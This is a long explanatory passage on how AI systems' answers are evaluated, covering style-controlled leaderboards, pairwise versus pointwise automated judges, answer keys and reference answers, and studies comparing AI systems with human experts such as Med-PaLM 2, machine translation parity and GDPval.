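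On public sites such as Chatbot Arena, one model may write two sentences and another a page with headings, lists and bold type. In 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for these differences, usually known as style control, and found that length had the largest effect. In 2025 they made the corrected ranking the default. The correction adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

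$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (a - b) + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here $x_1$ might be the difference in length between the two answers and $x_2$ the difference in the number of headings. The votes determine each $\beta$, which measures how much that feature helps an answer win. The gap $a - b$ then estimates how the systems would compare if their answers had the same style.

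Suppose voters compare systems A and B 1,000 times. A's answer is longer in 800 votes, and A wins 65% of those. B's answer is longer in the other 200, and A wins 35% of those. A's overall win rate is 59%, equivalent to a lead of 63 Elo points. But the longer answer wins 65% of the time whichever system wrote it. If $x_1$ is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, then $\beta_1$ is 0.62 and the gap $a - b$ is zero, so the correction attributes A's whole lead to length.

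Correcting for length leads to the right conclusion if the extra length in system A's answers is padding. If A's answers are longer because they explain more, the correction takes away credit that A deserves. An evaluator cannot tell from the votes which is the case, because the statistical model includes the number of words but not how useful they are. The correction also needs some votes in which A's answer is shorter than system B's. If A's answers are always longer than B's by the same amount, the evaluator cannot separate the effect of length from the difference in quality using only votes between A and B, and has to assume that length matters as much for these two systems as it does for others.

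Style control corrects only for the features in its formula, such as length and the number of headings. A confident tone is harder to measure, and correcting for length doesn't help when voters can't tell that an answer is wrong. The corrected score still measures what voters prefer, with the influence of a few visible features removed.

### Are automated judges easier to sway when they compare?

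Two studies found that automated judges were more easily distracted when they compared answers than when they scored them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) first recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had a model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more flattering, or more wordy and complex, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer then won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and about 9% when it scored them separately. The four judges, which saw each pair in both orders, were open models from the Llama and Qwen families with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

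Some of those changes may not have been mistakes, because the rewriting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was much newer than the models that wrote the original answers and may have improved the writing in other ways. The low figure for scoring might also reflect a coarse scale. When two answers were equally good by design, the judges gave them identical scores between 85% and 93% of the time. A judge that gave nearly every answer the same score would rarely be swayed by distractions, but its scores would be of little use for comparing answers.

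A second experiment in the study by Tripathi and colleagues makes bluntness a less likely explanation, because scores did respond to real differences in quality. The tasks had formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. One answer followed every rule and the other broke one, two or all three. With neutral wording, judges usually identified the better answer through both comparison and scoring. When the worse answer was more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparison, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but barely changed for scoring. The tasks concerned instruction-following, and the study did not test whether judges noticed factual errors.

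Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that which format works better depends on the answers being judged. They used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs of answers and 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer looks attractive but fails to follow the instruction. They also tested PREPAIR, a method in which the judge writes an assessment of each answer alone, then uses both to choose a winner. The table shows how often four OpenAI models, all since superseded, agreed with the human verdicts.

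| Judge | Adversarial pairs: scoring | Adversarial pairs: comparing | Adversarial pairs: PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: scoring | Ordinary pairs: comparing | Ordinary pairs: PREPAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
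| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Comparison did worse than scoring on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones. Scoring was at some disadvantage on the ordinary pairs because whole-number scores often tie. But comparison also did better on a separate set of 358 mostly ordinary pairs with no ties and finer scores.

Whether an evaluator should use comparison or scoring depends on how common attractive but faulty answers are. With GPT-4o-mini, comparison was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than scoring on ordinary pairs and 10.0 points less accurate on adversarial ones, so scoring would be more accurate overall only if more than about 35% of pairs were adversarial. With GPT-4o, that threshold is about 90%, and comparison was only 1.9 points less accurate on adversarial pairs, a difference of about six pairs. The gap may therefore be smaller still for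 current models.

Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it. In another case, the task was to give a single example of artificial intelligence, and GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred an answer that listed many uses because it was broader. When the model first assessed each answer alone, it correctly described the list as not following the instruction.

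Neither study shows that people are more easily swayed when they compare answers than when they score them separately. Tripathi and colleagues tested no human judges, and Jeong and colleagues used human verdicts as the standard of correctness, so their results can't show when people are wrong. The difference between comparing and scoring may also be larger for a model than for a person. A model scoring one answer has no access to the others unless the evaluator includes them, whereas a person remembers the last few answers and so makes some comparison even when scoring separately.

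A similar effect may occur in people. Jeong and colleagues cite older psychological experiments in which people facing complex choices relied on only part of the information. Judges who compare two long answers in a hurry may well do the same. A direct test would take pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, make the worse one longer or sound more confident without changing its content, and randomly assign people to score the answers individually or compare them.

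### Remedies and their limits

The easiest bias to deal with is a preference for the answer in a particular position. Suppose judges are equally satisfied with A and B but choose the answer on the left 60% of the time. A appears to be better if it is always on the left, but its expected win rate is 50% if it is on the left for a random half of the questions. The bias still adds noise to individual verdicts, and swapping the order doesn't correct for biases toward length or tone, because an answer's length and tone are the same in either position.

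With an automated judge, the evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and count a tie when the verdict changes. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to choose a winner each time, and 47.1% of its pairs ended as ties, close to the 50% expected from random choices. The evaluator should report how many ties came from changed verdicts, because a high number shows that the judge is unreliable, not that the answers are equally good.

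An evaluator can reduce the effect of length by giving both systems the same word limit. This is a fair test if the systems will have the same limit in actual use. Otherwise, it measures how well they write short answers, even though people may not use them that way. The evaluator can also keep only the pairs of answers with similar lengths. But a system that usually writes long answers may be brief only on easy questions, so the remaining pairs may not represent the full set.

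Automated judges, at least, are better at rejecting attractive but faulty answers if they first assess each answer alone. PREPAIR improved on plain comparison for all four models on the adversarial pairs, though by only 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs it lowered accuracy by about three points for two of the models. Human judges could similarly write down the faults in each answer before seeing the other, which would help them avoid overlooking a fault because both answers have it. However, Song and colleagues found that translators marked errors more consistently when they saw both translations. It would be sensible to have judges note faults separately, then see both answers and revise their notes if needed before choosing. This takes longer, and the answer they read first may still influence how they read the second.

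Asking about correctness and style separately prevents a judge from trading one for the other without saying so, but the two judgements may still not be independent. Hosking and colleagues gave workers some answers that belonged to a different question. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have let a low opinion of the whole answer affect their other ratings. The order of the questions also matters, since workers who checked for specific errors first gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

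Asking workers a separate question about correctness is also reliable only if they check the facts carefully. The workers who missed most of the factual errors were told to look up claims on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay across all the tasks was more than £13 an hour. If they earned about that rate for the error checks, they had less than three minutes to read two answers, check their facts and look for several other kinds of error.

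## What does a reference answer add, and when does it mislead?

An expert who writes a reference answer does the fact-checking once, so later judges don't have to repeat it. The reference also gives every judge the same standard. Judges can check whether an answer agrees with it, which is easier than deciding whether the answer is good. But this check can give the wrong result if the reference is wrong or out of date, or if a good answer takes another approach.

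*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats judging with and without a reference answer as separate tasks for an automated judge. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) contains an example that shows the risk of judging without one. A system had to pick out the relevant one of three statements by politicians and decide whether it was true. The correct response was that the third statement was relevant and true. The automated judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had the source text but no reference answer. It gave 100 out of 100 to the correct response and also to two others that called the same statement false, a contradiction that anyone with the reference answer would have seen.

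### A human example beside the model's text

A reference can also help with writing that has no single correct answer, because it gives the judge an example of good work. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested this with short stories. For each of 200 prompts, they had one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, both cut to at most 150 words. Online workers rated the stories from 1 to 5. Some saw only human stories, some only GPT-2 stories, and others both stories for the same prompt. Three English teachers rated all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later.

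| Average mark | Workers, one story at a time: human | Workers, one story at a time: GPT-2 | Workers, both stories: human | Workers, both stories: GPT-2 | Teachers: human | Teachers: GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 3.86 to 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
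| Likability | 3.37 to 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

The ranges in the first column come from three groups of workers who marked the same human stories on different days. Workers who saw one story at a time gave GPT-2 much the same marks as the human writers. Workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together marked GPT-2 clearly lower on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handled well. The teachers drew the same distinction without seeing the stories together. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their standards, and that having the human story alongside would have made this easier. Most workers marked only one or two stories, so they had no chance to do the same.

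The workers agreed no better when they saw the human story. Krippendorff's alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.10 without it and 0.06 with it. If the teachers are right, the example made the average marks more valid, but individual marks were still too unreliable to be of much use. GPT-2's stories tended to wander from the prompt, so a human example would probably make less difference to the marks given to a current model's stories.

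### Matching a short answer to the key

Answer keys work best for short factual questions, but even there the evaluator has to decide what counts as agreement. The simplest method is exact matching, in which a program converts the answer to lowercase, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts it only if the result is identical to an answer in the key. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives an example in which the key is "8 September 2010" and a system writes "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010." Exact matching rejects this answer even though the date is right.

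Another method gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's words that are in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The sentence about the game has nine words after the program removes "the". Three of them are in the key, so precision is 3/9, recall is 3/3 and the score is 0.50. A system that answered "9 September 2010" would share two of its three words with the key and score 0.67. The wrong date scores higher because the formula weights every word equally.

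These methods lowered the scores of language models most, which tend to answer in sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) reports human judgements of 12 systems' answers to 301 questions. Exact matching accepted 12.6% of the answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, while the human judges accepted 71.4%. When the same model was given 64 example questions with answers, it scored 33.9% by exact matching and 75.8% by human judgement, which moved it from eleventh place to first.

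Kamalloo and colleagues examined the 493 answers that exact matching had wrongly rejected. Half meant the same as the reference answer in different words, and another 15% were more specific or less specific than it, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". But 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. For example, the reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", when the correct answer was "Mestizos". A judge who checked only for agreement with the reference would have marked "Mestizos" wrong.

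### Judging whether two answers mean the same

Evaluators now usually give an automated judge the question, the key and the system's answer, and ask whether the answer has the same meaning as the key. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) use this method in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that *Thomson* (2026) also includes among its tests. They started from an older OpenAI set and had 1,218 questions when they checked the keys against other sources. They dropped 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted, and corrected some of the remaining keys.

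To find answers that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues then had the automated judge grade each answer ten times, with a setting that made its output more random, and read the answers whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were one cause of the variation. The old instructions required a number to be right to the last significant figure, so an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle failed against a key of 2,111,578. The new keys state an acceptable range. That change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, a gain larger than the 0.4 points between second and third place in the final ranking. Wider ranges probably raise other systems' scores too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

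The judge can grade an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third grade keeps an admission of ignorance from being counted as a wrong guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%, so GPT-5 had far more correct answers overall (50.9% against 19.2%). On the questions that each attempted, they were almost equally accurate, at 53.8% and 54.1%.

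The instructions to the judge include a worked example, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The key is "Malia and Sasha".

| The system's answer | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| Only Malia | Incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect |
| Two children, one of them Malia, but unsure about the other | Not attempted |
| Malia and Sasha, with their dates of birth | Correct |

The first and third answers give the same name, but the third gets a milder grade because it states that something is missing. An evaluator who gave half marks for one name out of two would grade them the same. Neither rule is more correct, so a reader needs to know which one the evaluator used.

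Extra claims are harder to deal with. Haas and colleagues tell the judge to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the key. If the last system in the table had given the wrong year for Malia's birth, its answer would still pass. *Cortex* (2026) uses a stricter rule for the same kind of question and fails an answer that adds a false claim. The answer with the wrong year would then be incorrect, provided the judge noticed the error. But the key contains only two names, so the judge would have to know the date already or do the kind of checking that the key was meant to save.

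Keys can also become outdated. If the question had asked for the daughters' ages, a key written in December 2025 would have listed 27 and 24. A year later, judges using that key would fail every system that gave the right ages and pass any that gave the old ones. Adding more judges would not help, because they would all follow the same key.

One remedy is to let the judge consult other evidence when an answer doesn't match the key. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), the judge first compares the answer with a list of accepted answers. If none matches, it reads a note of relevant facts from Wikipedia and decides whether they support the answer. The judge can then accept a correct answer that the key's author didn't think of. It still accepts a wrong answer that matches a wrong key, because it reads the note only when there is no match.

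### Questions with several good answers

Agreement is harder to define for longer answers, because two experts may include different facts without either being wrong. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested systems on questions a doctor might ask about a patient's records when admitting the patient to hospital. A model drafted the answer keys, and physicians reviewed them. A typical key is based on five facts from the records. An automated judge measures fact recall, the share of the key's facts that appear in the system's answer, and fact precision, the share of the answer's facts that appear in the key.

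For 100 of the questions, Cahoon and colleagues generated more specific interpretations, each with its own answer. An interpretation might limit the question to a certain period or to one aspect of an illness. Four physicians then decided which of these answers also correctly answered the original question. They found at least one further valid interpretation for 87 of the 100 questions, with an average of 3.18.

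A single reference answer can lower a system's score for a choice that the question left open. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient's history of pancreatitis. The reference answer lists five facts about when the attacks happened, but the system gives one of those facts and four about the attacks' causes and treatment, so its fact recall is 0.2. If another doctor had written the reference answer with causes and treatment in mind, the system's answer might have scored 0.8.

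When Cahoon and colleagues scored each answer against whichever valid key suited it best, average recall rose by 0.12 and precision by 0.14. The ranks of the best and worst systems did not change, but one configuration of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 rose from tenth to fourth for recall. These gains are an upper limit, and Cahoon and colleagues themselves call the method optimistic. The best of several scores can never be lower than the first, and it will usually be higher even if the scores differ only by chance. If a system's scores against four equally suitable keys varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the four would be about 0.10 above the average.

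An evaluator can avoid some of this by asking a more precise question. If a doctor asks for the dates of attacks in the last two years, one reference answer may be enough. But real users often ask vague questions, and a test made only of precise questions would not show how well a system handles vague ones.

Similarly, low fact precision doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is wrong, because the score also falls when the answer includes true information that the key leaves out. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.43 when it worked from the patient's most recent notes, but when Cahoon and colleagues checked a sample of answers from different systems against the records, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to them. Some of the extra information may have wasted the doctor's time, but comparing an answer with the key can't distinguish useful additions from padding or errors.

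### How experts build a key

Evaluators can at least make sure that an answer key doesn't depend on one person's memory or habits. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful procedure for 62 open-ended questions on subjects from mathematics to professional knowledge.

1. An expert with at least five years' experience in the field drafted the answer. The experts declared in writing that they had no connection with the companies whose models the study would test.
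2. At least two other experts independently reviewed the draft for accuracy, completeness and clarity.
3. If the reviewers disagreed, the experts revised the answer until all of them accepted that it contained the essential content.
4. The experts kept most answers to between 150 and 400 words and wrote them in a neutral style, without the bullet points and headings that models favour.

Independent review of a reference answer catches mistakes, and discussion helps separate essential points from one expert's preferences. Without this distinction, judges might reward an answer for resembling the reference. However, a reference answer agreed on by three people is still only one text, with one selection of points.

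The judges were 47 volunteers from technical and professional fields. Before starting, they had to match at least 80% of the experts' ratings on five practice questions. Each then rated ten systems' answers to all 62 questions on a scale from 1 (completely unfaithful to the key) to 5 (completely faithful). Claude and Gemini averaged between 3.0 and 3.1, and the other eight systems averaged between 1.8 and 1.9.

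Aledhari and colleagues concede that these ratings measure agreement with one expert answer, not correctness. A valid answer with a different structure or emphasis could get a low rating, so they recommend using several expert answers per question in future. They doubt that style explains the gap between the two groups of systems, because the gap ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points of their scale across questions whose expert answers were all in the same style. But this variation doesn't rule out a mismatch of emphasis, because a system could choose the same points as the expert on some questions and different ones on others.

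The mathematics ratings seem to reflect more than correctness. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, averaged about 1.8. A model that strong is unlikely to have got most of the questions wrong, so many of its correct answers probably lost marks for differing from the key in other ways. The judges' training may have contributed, since it taught them to rate as the experts did. The judges also rated the answers with the systems' names removed, but they had collected those answers from the systems' websites themselves, and some may have remembered which system wrote what.

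### When an automated judge disagrees with the key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated judges follow the reference answer even when it is wrong. They took factual questions with known answers and replaced some of the reference answers with false ones. For each question they also prepared two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one, which gave four combinations of reference and candidate.

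| Key shown to the judge | Answer that matches the true key | Answer that matches the false key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True key | Should pass | Should fail |
| False key | Should fail | Should pass |

The judge only had to check whether an answer agreed with the key, so a false key should have made no difference. Some false keys were answers to other questions in the same set, such as the name of an unrelated person. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. These are the accuracies of four of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

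| Judge | True key | False key from another question | True key | Plausible false key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

GPT-4o did no better with unrelated false keys than a judge that gave every answer the same grade, which would score 50%. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the false key. GPT-5 mostly followed its instructions. Newer judges may do at least as well, but larger ones won't necessarily, because some larger models in the study did worse than smaller ones of the same family.

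Lee and colleagues traced the failures to conflicts between the key and the answer the judge itself would have given. When the replacement key matched that answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was larger when the false key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. A firmer instruction to follow the key helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points on the science questions with unrelated keys. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points on those questions but helped when the false keys were plausible.

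These keys were deliberately false, so a judge that rejects one is correct. But an evaluator can't tell from the grades whether the judge relied on the key or on its own answer. A judge also shouldn't override a key that is more reliable than it is. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions, the judge's own answer is wrong for 200, the errors are independent, and the judge and the key never make the same mistake. The judge will disagree with the key on 224 questions and be right on only 24 of them. It would do better to follow the key when grading and report the disagreements. An expert who reviewed those 224 questions would find all 30 wrong keys.

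### Do human experts override the key?

Lee and colleagues did not test this. People took part in their study only to check that the false keys and matching answers were as intended. The other studies give hints, but none measures how often an expert overrides a key or defers to one that seems doubtful.

The judges in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues found wrong keys, but they didn't know which answers were keys and could use a search engine. They might have been less sceptical if the screen had presented "K'iche" as the correct answer. The physicians who reviewed the medical keys knew that they were reviewing keys, and only 508 of the 675 question-and-answer pairs passed their review. But they were asked to look for faults, and some pairs were dropped because the question was not clinically relevant. The volunteers who rated answers against the experts' keys, by contrast, had an incentive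 to agree with the experts, because they could not take part until their ratings matched the experts'.

Lee and colleagues' design would work with human graders. An evaluator could give specialists a mix of true keys and plausible false ones from their own field, ask them to grade answers by the key, and count how often they departed from it. Half of the specialists could also have a separate box for reporting that a key seemed wrong. If that half followed the key more closely than the rest, the box would be worth adding to ordinary evaluations. Without it, an expert who doubts a key has to choose between breaking the instructions and giving a grade that seems false.

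## What does it show when a system beats an expert's answer?

A system graded against an expert's answer key can at best match the expert, but it can win when judges compare its answer with the expert's. Developers have reported such wins since at least 2021. Whether a win means the system is as good as an expert depends on how good the expert's answer was and what the judges were able to notice.

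### One system against two opponents

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that searched the web through a text-only browser, collected quotations and wrote an answer with citations. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges compared the system's answers with two sets of human ones, and ties counted as half a win.

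| | Against demonstrators | Against Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the human answer | Contractors using the same browser | The forum user with the most votes |
| Citations | Shown for both answers | Removed from WebGPT's answer |
| Instructions to judges | Long, with an emphasis on support from sources | Short |
| WebGPT's win rate | 56% | 69% |

If the two comparisons had differed only in the opponent, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that the demonstrators' answers beat the Reddit answers about 64% of the time. But the judges, their instructions and the citations also differed, so the two win rates don't show how much better the demonstrators' answers were.

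Nakano and colleagues removed the citations because Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so judges could have used them to identify WebGPT's answer. They also wanted the opinion of ordinary readers, so they hired new judges who had never seen the detailed criteria. But removing the citations made facts harder to check, and WebGPT's style still differed from a forum post. Many questions on the forum also get only a few low-effort answers. Nakano and colleagues therefore consider the 56% more meaningful.

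The demonstrators were not specialists in the subjects they wrote about. Most had a degree, and they took about 15 minutes per answer. WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a scoring model, trained on human comparisons, rated highest. With this selection, the system beat the same system without it 68% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that a single unselected answer would have beaten the demonstrators' answer only about 37% of the time. Someone who uses the system may not care how many drafts it discards, but the demonstrators had no such help in choosing what the judges would like.

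### Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, compared answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 with answers written by physicians to 1,066 medical questions of the kind the public asks. The judges were also physicians. They didn't know who had written which answer, and none of them judged their own. They compared each pair in nine respects, with ties allowed, but were not asked to pick an overall winner.

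The last column of the table is an inference about length, not a result of the study.

| What the judges compared | Who did better more often | Likely effect of a longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with medical consensus | Med-PaLM 2 | Unclear |
| Understanding of the question | Med-PaLM 2 | Unclear |
| Recall of relevant facts | Med-PaLM 2 | Helps |
| Reasoning | Med-PaLM 2 | Helps |
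| Omission of important information | Med-PaLM 2 | Helps |
| Inaccurate or irrelevant content | Physicians | Hurts |
| Demographic bias | Med-PaLM 2 | Unclear |
| Extent of possible harm | Med-PaLM 2 | Unclear |
| Likelihood of possible harm | Med-PaLM 2 | Unclear |

On 140 questions from the same sources, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, and the physicians' was 337.5. A longer answer has room for more facts, more reasoning and more irrelevant material, which fits four of the nine results. Length is a less obvious explanation for the other five. For example, judges thought Med-PaLM 2 better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of comparisons, which padding alone would not achieve.

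The physicians had no time limit and could look things up. But they knew only that they were writing for a lay person of average reading ability, with no particular patient in mind, and they saw no examples of what the judges would value. Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 partly on 64 examples from the same three collections of questions. The physicians might well have written more than about 60 words if they had known that judges would look for omissions.

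Singhal and colleagues had earlier asked physicians to score answers one at a time, and found the system and the physicians roughly equal. The comparison found clear differences. It may be the more sensitive method, but it also used more than seven times as many questions, so the format may explain little of the change in results.

### How a claim of parity came apart

Machine translation researchers have retested a well-known claim that a system had matched human experts, to see how much it depended on the evaluation conditions. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. By that definition, its system had reached parity with professional translators.

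A weak test makes this kind of parity easier to reach. If judges truly preferred the human translation 55% of the time, a test with 189 independent verdicts would miss that preference about seven times in ten. An evaluator who wants to claim parity should decide beforehand how large a difference would still be negligible. If the limits are 45% and 55%, the whole 95% interval for the win rate should lie between them. This takes about 400 independent comparisons even if the observed rate is exactly 50%.

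*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier reassessment, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), and uses the original translations. The researchers varied who judged, how much text the judges saw, which human translation the system's was compared with and what language the text was first written in. The percentages in the table show how often judges preferred each translation for accuracy, and the remaining verdicts were ties. The other numbers are ratings calculated from rankings, where higher is better.

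| What changed | Weaker test | Stronger test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | Language-technology researchers: human 1.32, machine 0.94 | Professional translators: human 2.25, machine 1.20* |
| Context | Single sentences: human 41.4%, machine 49.5% | Whole articles: human 52.0%, machine 37.0%* |
| Human translation | Heavily edited version: human 50.0%, machine 41.0% | Original version: human 52.0%, machine 37.0%* |
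| Source text | Translated from English: human 0.77, machine 1.06 | Written in Chinese: human 1.94, machine 1.20* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. In each row, the weaker test shows no significant difference and the stronger one shows that the human translation was better.

The professional translators agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, though both values are low. Läubli and colleagues think the researchers overlooked finer differences between the translations.

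Some mistakes are visible only when sentences are read together. In one article, the system translated an event's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and in the next sentence as "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A judge who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has no reason to suspect that the name is wrong. Excluding ties, judges preferred the machine's translation in 54% of verdicts on single sentences and 42% of those on whole articles.

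The heavily edited version came from another translation company, where a native speaker had revised the English. It read well, but words that carried meaning were missing from 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 22 in the original human translation and 34 in the machine translation. When judges compared the two human versions of whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the original 64% of the time and the edited one 27%. Both were professional translations, so calling a system "as good as a professional" could mean quite different things depending on which one it was compared with.

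The source text mattered because half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and these sentences used a less varied vocabulary. They were therefore easier for the machine and gave the human translator less chance to do better.

Läubli and colleagues also checked the preferences against a count of errors. A bilingual researcher, who didn't know which translation was which, found at least one error in 81 of 150 sentences from the original human translation and in 118 from the machine translation. This is better evidence than the preferences alone, although it comes from one person. The other experiments used only four or five judges for each result, and all the texts were news articles. But a larger evaluation in 2019, which used original source texts and gave judges more context, also found that human translation was significantly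 better for English and Czech than a system that had beaten it the year before.

Translation systems have improved since then, but the same conditions apply to question answering. Judges need to know the subject and read the whole answer, since one paragraph may contradict another. The expert's answer has to be good. The questions shouldn't favour either side, as they would if an evaluator took them from web pages that already contain a polished answer, or kept only questions that earlier systems had handled well.

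### Professional work in 44 occupations

*GDPval*, an OpenAI test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), meets several of these conditions on a large scale. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a revenue forecast or a presentation, come from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied finished work for each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its files and ranked unlabelled responses, one of which was the professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt.

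The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. By the same count, random verdicts would agree 50% of the time if there were no ties, and 56% if wins, ties and losses were equally common. The experts therefore achieved only about 35% to 42% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which leaves a lot of room for taste or mistakes even in an hour's work by a specialist.

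At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. GPT-5 won or tied about 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was especially strong on appearance, including formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy but lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as stray black squares in more than half of its PDF files. A prompt telling it to check both its facts and its layout removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

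One reason to be careful about applying these win rates to question answering is that a file's appearance may affect them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* gives Claude's win rate as 48% for PowerPoint files but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. The systems did worst on plain text, the format closest to an ordinary answer. However, the plain-text tasks came from a different mix of occupations, so the file type may not be the cause.

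The systems also had unusually clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. People often ask question-answering systems short, vague questions, and a human expert would ask what they meant. A comparison in which neither side can ask doesn't test that skill. Evaluations of question answering can still use the study's design, in which judges from the right field compare unlabelled work and give a written reason for every verdict.

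Scores have risen quickly since the launch. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses the 70.9% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, had scored against the professionals by December 2025. Arora calls this a win rate, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, notes that the public leaderboard lists both wins alone and wins plus ties. Readers need to know which measure a figure uses before comparing it with the 47.6% at launch.

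### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) adds a minimum standard to the comparison. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, each with the work that a paid professional produced for it. Half of the projects took the professional at least 11.5 hours. For each project, three graders decide by majority whether the system's work meets the client's brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

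In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects (six out of 240). That autumn, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied nearly half of its GDPval comparisons. Both tests count a tie in the system's favour, so the treatment of ties can't explain the gap. The projects were longer than the GDPval tasks, and many called for video, sound or three-dimensional design. Graders found that 36% of the systems' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. A system that writes answers in text will seldom fail in these ways, so the 2.5% is weak evidence about the quality of its answers.

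Systems have since improved a great deal on these projects too. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists November 2026 pass rates of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

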